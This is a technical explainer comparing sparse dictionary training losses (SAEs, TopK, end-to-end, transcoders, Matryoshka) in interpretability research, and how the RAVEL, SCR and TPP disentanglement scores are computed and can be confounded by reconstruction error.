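# Disentanglement and steering scores of sparse dictionaries by training objective

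## Sparse dictionaries, their training losses and the supervised alternatives

A sparse dictionary is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, use dictionaries to find and edit the parts of a model that represent single concepts. Disentanglement tests check whether an edit can change one attribute, such as the country a model assigns to a city, without changing another, such as the city's language. Steering edits push the model's writing toward a chosen topic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the most common kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), back to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. Researchers now also train dictionaries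 on several other losses, each of which defines a good dictionary differently. Whether the choice of loss makes edits cleaner is an empirical question, and judging the evidence requires knowing what each loss contains and how the supervised methods used for comparison differ.

### Activations, latents and L0

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which works on each token's vector separately (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). Each sublayer adds its output to the existing vector. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one token and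 one layer is an activation, written h below. In GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, h has 768 entries.

The individual units of a network tend to respond to many unrelated things, so reading them one at a time explains little. A dictionary replaces h with a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. It does this in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It produces z, which has one entry for each latent. The simplest choice for the activation function σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction dᵢ of latent i, so the reconstruction is b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ and so on. A latent's value varies from token to token, but its direction stays fixed once training ends. The number of latents is the dictionary's width. In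 *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave their dictionaries 46,080 latents for the 768 entries of GPT-2 small's activations.

Two measurements describe any such dictionary. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, cover values from 20 to 1,000. Reconstruction error is the gap h − ĥ, usually reported as its squared length averaged over tokens. It also has a behavioural counterpart: put ĥ in place of h, let the model run on, and see how much worse it predicts text. SAEBench expresses this as

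loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the model's ordinary prediction loss, H* its loss with ĥ inserted, and H₀ its loss with the activation set to zero. A score of 1 means that the swap costs nothing.

Lower L0 generally means higher reconstruction error, and for years most new dictionary designs aimed to improve this tradeoff. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a good tradeoff does not guarantee an informative dictionary. For example, an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct perfectly by giving every activation its own latent.

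### The losses side by side

In the table, λ sets the strength of a sparsity penalty. y and ŷ are the model's next-token probabilities when it runs with h and with ĥ, respectively, and aₖ and âₖ are the activations at a later layer k in the same two runs. For the transcoder, u is the input of an MLP and ô is the transcoder's output. ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone.

| Dictionary | Quantity minimised | Rewards | Ignores |
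|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with penalty | ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ | Closeness to the activation, with small latent values | What later layers do with the activation |
| TopK or BatchTopK SAE | ‖h − ĥ‖², with the number of active latents fixed | Closeness to the activation | What later layers do with the activation |
| End-to-end | KL(ŷ, y) + λ Σ zᵢ | Unchanged predictions | The activation itself, and the route to the prediction |
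| End-to-end with downstream term | KL(ŷ, y) + λ Σ zᵢ + β Σₖ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖² | Unchanged predictions and unchanged later activations | The activation at the dictionary's own layer |
| Transcoder | ‖MLP(u) − ô‖² + λ Σ zᵢ | Computing what the MLP computes | Whatever other sublayers wrote to the stream |
| Nested (Matryoshka) SAE | Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖² over several prefix sizes m | Reconstruction from the early latents alone as well as from all of them | What later layers do with the activation |

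The penalty in the first row is the sum of the latent values. It replaces L0, the number of active latents, which changes only in whole-number jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Lengthening the decoder directions and shrinking the latent values to match would lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction. Braun and colleagues prevent this by holding the directions at unit length, while Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, multiplies each latent's value by the length of its direction before summing. The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. For example, if a latent has a unit-length direction and a correct value of 1, its share of the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, where z is its actual value. This is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.1 the latent settles at 0.95.

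TopK removes that pull. It keeps the K largest encoder outputs on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the main loss is squared error alone. BatchTopK applies the rule to a whole batch. With K = 40 and 2,048 tokens, it keeps the 81,920 largest values in the batch, so a complicated token can use more than 40 latents and a simple one fewer. Outside training there is no batch to rank, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual substitute, a single threshold calibrated on the training data. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) presents the method as a small modification of the activation function. *Priors in Time* (2025) reaches the same view mathematically, writing BatchTopK as ordinary squared error under a limit on the batch's average sparsity. Neither rule changes what the dictionary is trained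 to match, so a gain from ReLU to BatchTopK reflects a better sparsity mechanism and doesn't show whether reconstruction was the right target.

Braun and colleagues argued that it was the wrong one. Squared error weighs a component of the activation by its size, whatever its use. Suppose one component has length 3 and no later layer reads it, while another has length 0.5 and settles the next word. Leaving out the first costs 9 and leaving out the second costs 0.25, so a dictionary with limited capacity will spend it on the useless component. Their end-to-end loss drops the reconstruction term altogether. It inserts ĥ into the frozen model, lets the remaining layers run, and measures the KL divergence between the altered and the original predictions. (KL divergence is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie; it is zero when they agree.)

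Many different activations can lead to the same prediction, so a dictionary trained this way might reach the right output through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which also penalises squared error at every layer after the dictionary. Karvonen's later method adds KL divergence to the squared error at the dictionary's own layer, but only briefly at the end of training. At least three losses are therefore called "end-to-end" or something similar, and only Karvonen's contains the ordinary reconstruction term.

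A transcoder keeps squared error and moves the target. It reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. Dunefsky and colleagues say that SAEs and transcoders differ only in their training objective, which is right about the equations but leaves out something that matters for editing. An SAE on the residual stream tries to account for everything at that position. A transcoder accounts only for what one MLP adds, and the contributions of earlier sublayers pass it by. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, ran into this when they tried to apply SAEBench's unlearning and concept-erasure tests to transcoders. They could not translate them, because the tests need latents that hold all the information at a position. Their skip transcoder adds a plain linear path from input to output, and adding the identity matrix to that path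 turns it into a transcoder for the residual stream. (There are also cross-layer transcoders, which, in the description given by *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), learn jointly to predict contributions to all later MLPs.)

The nested loss keeps both the target and the squared error, but computes the error separately for several nested prefixes of the dictionary. With prefixes of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 latents, the loss has three error terms. Latent 500 contributes to all three and latent 10,000 only to the last. The first 1,000 latents have to reconstruct the target passably by themselves, which favours broad concepts. If a broad latent left some of its cases to a later, specialised one, the reconstructions from the smaller prefixes would get worse. A flat dictionary is the special case with one prefix, the full width. Bussmann and colleagues either fix the prefix sizes in advance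 or draw them afresh for each batch.

### What else changes along with the loss

Published comparisons rarely change only the loss. SAEBench sorts SAE variants by whether they alter the network's structure, its activation function or its loss, which shows which pairs are informative to compare. Its suite includes both a nested and a flat SAE that use BatchTopK. Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so a difference between those two at equal width and L0 comes from the nesting. Comparing a nested BatchTopK dictionary with a flat ReLU one would mix the effect of nesting with that of the sparsity rule.

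TopK sets L0 directly, while a penalty only influences it, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that their penalty-trained SAEs may miss their target L0. It is therefore safer to compare whole curves across a range of L0 than single dictionaries. Matching dictionaries on some other quantity still leaves L0 free to differ. Braun and colleagues picked three dictionaries that harm the model's predictions by similar amounts, but their L0 values were 69.4 for the ordinary loss, 27.5 for the end-to-end loss and 36.8 for the version with downstream terms. Any comparison of edits made with these dictionaries therefore mixes the effects of training loss and sparsity.

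The training data can also differ between methods. For an ordinary SAE, engineers store activations from many texts and shuffle them, which helps training. An end-to-end loss requires running the model forward on real sequences, so the activations can't be shuffled. Karvonen removed this difference by giving every method the same data in the same order, which denied the ordinary SAEs the usual benefit of shuffling.

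When comparing SAEs with transcoders, it is defensible to train the SAEs on either the MLP's inputs or its outputs, but an SAE can match a transcoder at only one of the two. Paulo and colleagues trained their SAEs on the outputs, with the same TopK rule and training tokens as their transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues used SAEs on the inputs for a blind human rating of latents, because whether a latent fires depends on its encoder, and a transcoder's encoder takes the MLP's input.

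### Two supervised baselines

A sparse dictionary learns its directions without concept labels. Each of the two baselines below uses labelled examples of a single concept to find only that concept.

The first is based on the interchange intervention, or activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input, copies part of the source's activation into the base run, and observes how the output changes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of entities and their attributes, uses the base prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt "Tokyo is a large city." If the answer changes from Europe to Asia, the copied part encodes the continent. When the same part is copied into a run on "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be French.

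Everything depends on which part to copy, and a single entry of the activation is usually a poor choice. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only when both are 1. Its activation has two entries, and the network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get them:

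h = p·(0.94, 0.34) + q·(−0.34, 0.94)

The network answers True when the two entries add up to more than 1.8. The sums for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0.60, 1.28 and 1.88, so it is always right. If we copy the first entry from the source (1,1) into the base (0,1) to carry p over, the result is (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the network still answers False. The network does represent p separately, but along a direction at an angle to the entries, so copying one entry does not fully carry p over.

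Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent. It learns a matrix R whose k rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and all are at right angles. The edit is

h′ = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base)

Multiplying the difference by R gives its k coordinates along the learned directions, and multiplying those coordinates by Rᵀ converts them back into a full-dimensional vector. The formula replaces the base's coordinates along those directions with the source's and leaves the components orthogonal to them unchanged. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

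Training updates only R and leaves the language model frozen. The loss is the cross-entropy between the edited model's answer and the answer that would be correct if the input had the source's attribute. In plain DAS the researcher picks the size k by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) offers a variant that learns k along with R. The plain loss covers only the change to the target attribute. Multi-task DAS, introduced by Huang and colleagues, adds terms that penalise changes to the other attributes.

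DAS is a strong enough search method that it can find directions that steer a network's output even when the network hasn't learned the task. Geiger and colleagues ran it on an untrained random network that performed at chance. DAS could not steer the output when the hidden layers were small, but once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-entry input, it found directions that steered the output toward the desired answers. A high DAS score therefore shows that some direction can control an attribute, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction in normal use.

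The difference-in-means direction requires much less. It is the mean activation on examples with a concept minus the mean on examples without it:

v = mean(h | concept present) − mean(h | concept absent)

Computing v requires no training loop and no knowledge of what the model should answer after an edit. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering and concept detection, computes v from 144 examples per concept, half of them positive. It scales v to unit length and steers with h′ = h + αv, tuning the strength α for each concept. Adding αv shifts the activation by the same amount whatever its starting value, whereas DAS sets a coordinate to a particular value.

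### One edit by three methods

Geiger and colleagues' network is small enough to illustrate all three kinds of edit. The base input is (0,1), with activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input is (1,0), with activation (0.94, 0.34). The edit should take p from the source and keep q from the base. A correct edit gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88 and flips the answer to True. Copying the source's whole activation fails because it also overwrites q, and the sum is only 1.28.

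With DAS, R is the single row (0.94, 0.34). Along that direction, the base has coordinate 0 and the source has coordinate 1. The edit adds 1 × (0.94, 0.34) to the base, giving (0.60, 1.28).

Difference-in-means can use the four possible inputs as its labelled examples. The two with p = 1 average to (0.77, 0.81) and the two with p = 0 average to (−0.17, 0.47). Their difference, v, is (0.94, 0.34), the same direction that DAS uses, so adding it to the base gives the same result. This agreement depends on q being equally common in both groups. If q were 1 in three quarters of the positive examples and one quarter of the negative ones, v would also contain half of q's direction, and every edit to p would move q by half a unit. Even with balanced examples, adding v to an input that already has p = 1 would push p to 2, a value that never occurs in the network's inputs.

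The dictionary's version swaps latents. It encodes both inputs, takes selected latent values from the source and the rest from the base, and decodes the mixture:

z′ = (1 − m) ⊙ z_base + m ⊙ z_source

h′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec

Here m is a mask with a 1 for each latent to swap and a 0 for each to keep, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For example, a dictionary could have two latents with values p and q and decoder directions (0.94, 0.34) and (−0.34, 0.94). If the base encodes to (0, 1) and the source to (1, 0), swapping the first latent gives (1, 1), which decodes to (0.60, 1.28). Clamping gives the same result without a source by setting the first latent to 1 by hand. To steer with their SAEs, Wu and colleagues skip the encoding and decoding and add a multiple of the latent's decoder direction directly to h.

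All three methods succeed here because the dictionary has exactly the right directions. In DAS the labels determine the directions, but a dictionary's directions are already set by its training loss, and the labels can only be used to select among them. The loss can therefore affect an edit, and small changes to the example show two ways it does.

Suppose first that the dictionary was trained with the penalty λ = 0.1, so that active latents sit at 0.95. The swapped code is then (0.95, 0.95), which decodes to (0.57, 1.22). The sum is 1.79, just under the threshold, so the edit fails even though it targets the right latent. Adding the base's own reconstruction error back in gives (0.55, 1.26), which is just over the threshold, and the edit works. How the error is handled can therefore decide whether an edit succeeds. DAS has no such error because a rotation can be undone exactly, while Huang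 and colleagues note that an SAE is invertible only when its reconstruction error is zero. In practice, adding the error back does not always help. SAEBench adds it in its probe-based tests but omits it from its attribute swaps, where including it often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02.

The second failure comes from sparsity. Consider a dictionary with three latents: one for p without q, one for q without p, and one for both together. A ReLU encoder can produce this code, and it reconstructs all four inputs perfectly. It is also sparser than the code with two clean latents, one for p and one for q. Averaged over the four inputs, L0 drops from 1 to 0.75 and the sum of latent values from 1 to about 0.85. A flat loss with a sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the three-latent code, and TopK with K = 1 rules out the clean pair. But with three latents, no fixed choice of latents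 transfers p alone for every pair of inputs. With base (0,1) and source (1,1), swapping the "p without q" latent does nothing, because it is zero for both inputs. Swapping the "both" latent brings in p along with a second copy of q. Bussmann and colleagues call this problem feature composition, and their example is a single latent for "red triangle" in place of one for red and one for triangle. A nested loss with a prefix of two latents adds reconstruction error for the three-latent code, because any two of its latents leave some input unreconstructed, but adds none for the clean pair.

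A real dictionary has thousands of latents, so evaluators have to choose which ones to swap. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the latents and kept those with large weights. SAEBench learns the mask m directly, by rewarding edits that change the target attribute and leave the others unchanged. Wu and colleagues start from a latent's automatically written description or, alternatively, take the latent that best separates their labelled examples. These methods can select different latents from the same dictionary, so a dictionary's score depends on the selection method as well as the training loss.

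## How the disentanglement scores are computed

Much of the evidence on whether a dictionary separates attributes comes from three scores. For RAVEL's disentangle score, evaluators swap latents between two inputs and check the language model's answer. For spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they delete latents and check the output of a probe, a small linear classifier applied to the activation. The scores differ in the value assigned to an edit that has no effect, how latents are chosen, and how reconstruction error is treated, so a gain of 0.05 on one is not comparable with a gain of 0.05 on another.

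### RAVEL with Paris and Tokyo

Huang and colleagues organised RAVEL around entities and attributes. An entity is a thing of a known type, such as the city Paris, and every entity of that type has the same set of attributes. For cities, these are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone. The dataset also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least 500 entities of each type.

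An attribute prompt mentions an entity and is meant to be completed with one of its attributes, as in "Paris is in the continent of". An entity prompt, usually a sentence from Wikipedia, mentions the entity without eliciting a specific attribute. The base input is always an attribute prompt, because the evaluation scores the answer. The source input can be either kind, because only its activation is used.

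Evaluators first discard prompts that the unedited model tends to answer incorrectly, because otherwise they could not tell whether an error came from the edit. For Meta's Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept 800 cities and 90 prompt templates, on which the unedited model answers correctly 97.1% of the time.

The test is the interchange intervention described earlier, applied at the last token of the entity's name. If the target is the continent, copying from Tokyo into Paris should change "Europe" to "Asia" and leave "French" unchanged.

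Let A be the target attribute and B any other attribute. Over many pairs of cities, the scores are

Cause(A) = share of A-prompts answered with the source's value of A

Isolate(A) = average, over all B ≠ A, of the share of B-prompts answered with the base's value of B

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Isolate(A)]

Suppose the three attributes are continent, country and language, and the target is continent. If 70 of 100 continent answers switch to the source's continent, the cause score is 0.70. If 60 of 100 country answers and 90 of 100 language answers stay the same, the isolate score is 0.75, and the disentangle score is 0.725. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured a cause score of 0.676 and an isolate score of 0.736 for a public dictionary of about 65,000 latents, so its disentangle score is 0.706.

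An edit earns cause credit only if it changes the target attribute to the source's value. When the source is Tokyo, an edit that changes Paris's continent to Africa earns no more credit than one that leaves it as Europe. For the isolate score, any change from the base's value on the other attributes counts as a failure, including a nonsensical answer. An edit that generally damages the activation therefore does poorly on both scores.

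A perfect score may also be impossible for any method. A city's country entails its continent, but a perfect edit of Paris's country to Japan must leave the model still placing Paris in Europe. Huang and colleagues concede that a model may not store two such attributes separately. Part of any shortfall from 1 can therefore be due to the language model rather than the dictionary.

### Why 0.5 is the floor

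An edit that fails to separate a city's continent from its other attributes can still average 0.5 across the cause and isolate scores. If the edit does nothing, Paris stays in Europe, so the cause score is 0, but its language is still French and its country is still France, so the isolate score is 1. If the edit turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect, the cause score is 1 and the isolate score is 0.

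Huang and colleagues report one result almost exactly at the idle extreme. They trained a mask over single entries of the activation to change the typical size of physical objects, and it had an isolate score of 98.0% and a cause score of 2.0%. The edit almost never worked, yet its average of 50.0% looks like half a success on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the entire activation scored 40.5% on entities held out from training, somewhat worse than the arithmetic suggests, probably because one token at one layer does not always carry the whole attribute.

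Disentangle scores can fall below the 0.5 reference point when an edit breaks the model's knowledge without replacing it with the source's value. The reference point rises if some test pairs share a value, because the idle edit, which changes nothing, gets those pairs right. RAVEL has only six continents, for example, and if the two entities in a quarter of the test pairs shared a continent, the idle edit would have a cause score of 0.25 and a disentangle score of 0.625. Evaluators can drop such pairs or report the idle edit's score on the same data.

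### SAEBench's version of RAVEL

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use two of RAVEL's five entity types, cities and Nobel laureates. The attributes are country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for laureates. They have Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, complete every RAVEL prompt about these entities, then keep the 500 entities and 90 templates on which it is most accurate. If an entity's name spans several tokens, they edit only the last one.

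Their procedure for selecting latents comes from Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. Each latent gets one trainable number, and w is the list of these numbers. In the swap formula given earlier, g takes the place of the fixed mask m:

g = s(w / T)

where s is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and T is a temperature. A latent with g = 0.5 takes the midpoint of its base and source values. A hard choice between 0 and 1 would give gradient descent nothing to work with, so training starts soft and hardens. SAEBench lowers T from 1 to 0.0001. A latent with w = 0.01 begins at g = 0.5025, almost exactly halfway, and ends at g = 1, a full swap.

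The mask trains for two epochs (passes through the data) on 7,000 examples. Half are cause examples, whose correct answer is the source's value, and half are isolation examples, whose correct answer is the base's value. The score comes from a separate set of 3,000 examples. To set a ceiling, Karvonen and colleagues train a DAS rotation and a mask together for ten epochs, which reaches 0.87. The usable range is therefore about 0.5 to 0.87, and a difference of 0.05 between two dictionaries is roughly a seventh of that range.

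In the original paper, Huang and colleagues chose latents with a linear classifier, which doesn't use the results of edits. Suppose a latent fires for French-speaking places. It helps to predict the country, so the classifier may select it, but swapping it then changes the language as well. In SAEBench, that change would raise the mask's training loss on the isolation examples, so training could exclude the latent from the mask. The classifier may also select a latent that predicts an attribute well but that no later layer uses to produce the answer.

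The two papers also split their data differently. RAVEL has one split that reserves entities for testing and another that reserves prompt templates, so a method must generalize to new cities or new wordings. Chaudhary and Geiger drew their training and test pairs from the same 40 cities, deliberately, to make the task easier for the dictionaries.

### The missing error term

After swapping latents, an evaluator has to turn the code back into an activation. Adding back the base's reconstruction error, e = h_base − ĥ_base, gives

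h′ = h_base + Σ gᵢ (zᵢ,source − zᵢ,base) dᵢ

Leaving it out gives

h′ = h_base − e + Σ gᵢ (zᵢ,source − zᵢ,base) dᵢ

When the reconstruction error is added back, the edit changes only the swapped latents, and a fully closed mask returns the original activation. Otherwise, even a closed mask replaces the activation with its reconstruction. SAEBench usually adds the error back for SCR and TPP but omits it for RAVEL.

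Better reconstruction alone can raise a dictionary's RAVEL score, although this is an inference from the formulas and not a published finding. For example, the model might still answer 98% of the attribute prompts correctly when it runs on one dictionary's reconstruction, but only 90% on another's. With both masks closed, the edit swaps nothing, and the dictionaries score 0.49 and 0.45. If the two dictionaries separate attributes equally well, each might score 0.75 with perfect reconstruction. Their actual scores would then be 0.735 and 0.675, provided reconstruction spoils answers at the same rates regardless of the swap. The gap of 0.06 comes entirely from reconstruction, although it would look like better disentanglement.

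Two experiments suggest that the damage can be this large or larger. Chaudhary and Geiger ran GPT-2 small on reconstructions with no swap. At layer 1, a TopK dictionary preserved 95% of the model's answers about cities, while a dictionary with an ordinary sparsity penalty preserved about half. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a working dictionary, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction into the activation, and its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. If the evaluation had restored the error, a closed mask could have scored about 0.5. The much lower score makes sense if the model had to run on a ruined reconstruction.

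Reconstruction is only one of several influences on the scores. On the prompts for testing country edits at layer 5 of GPT-2 small, two end-to-end dictionaries preserved 84% and 83% of the answers, against 77% for the penalty-trained one, but had lower disentangle scores. On the prompts for continent edits, they preserved fewer answers than it did. Karvonen and colleagues also saw the cause score drop when they restored the error. This may be because the part of Paris's representation that the dictionary misses contains traces of Europe, and restoring them would pull the answer toward the base's continent.

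When training losses are compared, the omission favors dictionaries that let the model still answer from ĥ. An end-to-end loss trains for something close to that, so it may gain an advantage that has little to do with separating attributes. If a nested dictionary reconstructs worse than a flat one but still scores higher on RAVEL, it does so even though the omission puts it at a disadvantage.

Reconstruction quality can also confound comparisons across sparsity levels. Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL scores tend to rise with L0, even beyond 400 active latents, and suggested that very sparse codes force several concepts into one latent. Better reconstruction at high L0 could produce the same trend. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because TPP scores rise with L0 even more strongly, and evaluators usually add the reconstruction error back when computing TPP.

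### Spurious correlation removal

SCR is an automated score based on SHIFT, an earlier procedure in which a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and deletes those irrelevant to its task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed the score in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. One dataset they use, Bias in Bios, consists of professional biographies labelled with occupation and gender. They train a probe to tell professors from nurses on a biased set containing only male professors and female nurses. Because gender and profession coincide perfectly in this set, the probe can rely on either, and it usually picks up some of both.

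A balanced test set, with men and women in both professions, shows that the probe mixes profession with gender. The two cues agree in half of the examples, as they did in training, and conflict in the other half, where any answer that is right about the profession is wrong about the gender. The probe's accuracies on the two labels can therefore add up to at most 1.5. For Pythia-70M, a small research model, the biased probe scored 0.72 on profession and 0.77 on gender, a total of 1.49.

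The evaluator now looks for gender latents to delete. A second probe, trained to predict gender, has a weight vector p. Each latent gets an attribution score:

I = (d · p) × (mean of z on one gender − mean of z on the other)

The first factor measures how strongly the latent's decoder direction d moves the gender probe, and the second how differently the latent fires for the two genders. For example, a latent with d · p = 0.8 and mean values of 2.0 and 0.1 gets a score of 1.52. Another with d · p = 1.5 and mean values of 3.0 and 2.9 gets only 0.15. It would move the probe more, but it is active for everyone. The evaluator sets the latents with the largest absolute scores to zero and tests the biased probe again. The score is

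SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy on profession before the deletion, and A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, both on the balanced set. A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. A score of 0 means the deletion did not improve the biased probe's accuracy, and a score of 1 means the deletion raised it to A_oracle.

Karvonen and colleagues raised profession accuracy from 0.72 to 0.91 with their best dictionary for Pythia-70M. If the oracle's accuracy were 0.95, the score would be 0.19 / 0.23, or about 0.83. Gender accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.52, close to chance, as it should when the removal succeeds. If the deletion had also removed profession information and lowered profession accuracy to 0.68, the score would have been −0.17.

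Either label can serve as the unwanted cue. On Gemma-2-2B the biased probe relied mainly on profession, so the 2024 evaluators deleted profession latents and measured how much gender accuracy recovered. How heavily the probe relies on one label depends partly on its training settings. With a large batch size, its gender accuracy on Gemma-2-2B stayed under 55%, which left too little gender signal to recover. The evaluators therefore reduced the batch size to get a more even mixture of the two signals.

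SAEBench averages the score over four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories. For the products, the second label is the reviewer's sentiment. SAEBench repeats the test with between 5 and 500 deleted latents. Karvonen and colleagues focus on the results for 20 latents, few enough that a person could inspect them by hand.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR requires texts with two labels that can be made to coincide, while TPP needs only one label with several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. The evaluator trains a separate probe for each class to distinguish its texts from a random mix of the others. The evaluator then uses the attribution formula to select latents for each class, but unlike in SCR, the sign matters, and only latents that push toward the class qualify.

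Let Aⱼ be the accuracy of the probe for class j, and Aᵢⱼ its accuracy after the evaluator has deleted the latents chosen for class i. Then

TPP = mean over i = j of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) − mean over i ≠ j of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)

In words, it is the average damage to the intended probe minus the average damage to the others. (SAEBench's appendix prints both differences the other way round, which would make good dictionaries negative. Its reported scores are positive, and Chanin describes the score as a difference of accuracy drops, as here.)

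The following invented accuracies show the calculation with three classes.

| Latents deleted | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accountant's | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Architect's | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Dentist's | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The intended probes lose 0.24, 0.18 and 0.24, an average of 0.22. The six unintended losses are 0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, an average of 0.015. TPP is the difference between the two averages, 0.205.

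An edit that has no effect on the probes scores 0 on TPP, as does one that damages every probe equally. The maximum score is well below 1. If half of each probe's test texts belong to its class, a probe that has lost its concept falls to about 0.5 accuracy, so even a perfect deletion scores a little under 0.5. Low scores are also ambiguous. An edit scores 0.05 if the intended probe loses 0.05 and the others lose nothing, but also if the intended probe loses 0.45 and the others lose 0.40. The dictionary's latents hold too little of the concept in the first case and far too much else in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires reporting both averages separately.

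### Deleting latents and swapping them

Karvonen and colleagues introduced the deletion scores because a swap can succeed even when the dictionary has captured only part of the concept. Suppose four latents are active on Paris and each adds 1 to the model's preference for "Europe", while a single latent active on Tokyo adds 6 to its preference for "Asia". Copying Tokyo's latent over to Paris changes the answer to "Asia", 6 against 4, even though all four Europe latents are still active. Deleting three of the Europe latents, by contrast, still leaves a preference of 1 for "Europe", which disappears only when the fourth is deleted too. A high SCR score thus requires the deleted latents to contain nearly all of the unwanted cue, or at least enough that the probe stops relying on it.

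SCR and TPP delete a fixed number of latents, which makes the requirement stricter. If a dictionary spreads gender over 60 latents, deleting 20 of them leaves most of the gender cue, even if all 60 respond only to gender. SAEBench's RAVEL mask has no fixed limit and could swap all 60. Splitting a concept into many narrow latents can therefore lower SCR and TPP scores with little effect on the RAVEL score.

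Restoring the error also affects the deletion scores, but in a different way. When the evaluator deletes a set of latents L, the probe receives h − Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over L. Any gender information that the dictionary failed to reconstruct is in the error, so deleting latents can't remove it. A dictionary that captures gender poorly may therefore score low on SCR, however cleanly its latents separate what they do capture. This is also an inference from the formula. The score still depends on reconstruction quality, even though restoring the error prevents the probe from receiving a bad reconstruction.

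Swapping values is more realistic than setting them to zero. Huang and colleagues favour interchange interventions because every copied value is one the model produced on an actual input. A biography with every gender latent set to zero may not correspond to any text the model has ever processed, even though zero is a normal value for any single latent, since nearly all latents are zero on a given token.

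The metrics also measure the effect of an edit at different points. RAVEL uses the language model's answer after all the remaining layers have run, so a successful edit has changed something the model uses. SCR and TPP use a linear probe on the edited layer. They show that a classifier can no longer read the concept there, which is weaker evidence about the model's behaviour. The probe also does not measure what later layers do, so a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output gets no direct credit for finding the directions those layers depend on. SCR and TPP are faster, however. With stored activations, SCR takes about six minutes per dictionary and TPP two, compared with 45 for RAVEL.

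### The share of supervision in each score

All three scores use labels to select latents, and SCR and TPP use them again at the read-out, so none of the scores measures an unsupervised method alone.

| Score | Decided with labels | Fixed by the dictionary | Idle edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, original selection | Which latents predict the attribute | Latent values and directions, and the reconstruction | About 0.5 |
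| RAVEL in SAEBench | Which latents to swap, learned from the results of edits | Latent values and directions, and the reconstruction | Half the share of answers that survive reconstruction |
| SCR | The biased probe, the probe for the unwanted cue, and the ranking of latents | How much of the cue a few latents hold, and what else they hold | 0 |
| TPP | One probe per class, and the ranking of latents | How much of each class a few latents hold, and how little they share | 0 |

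The mask has the most freedom because it has one trainable number per latent, or 65,000 for a dictionary with 65,000 latents. It can build an edit from latents with no obvious connection to countries or continents, but it cannot change their decoder directions. If one latent encodes both country and language, the edit must include both or neither. Without this restriction, the score would not reflect the dictionary.

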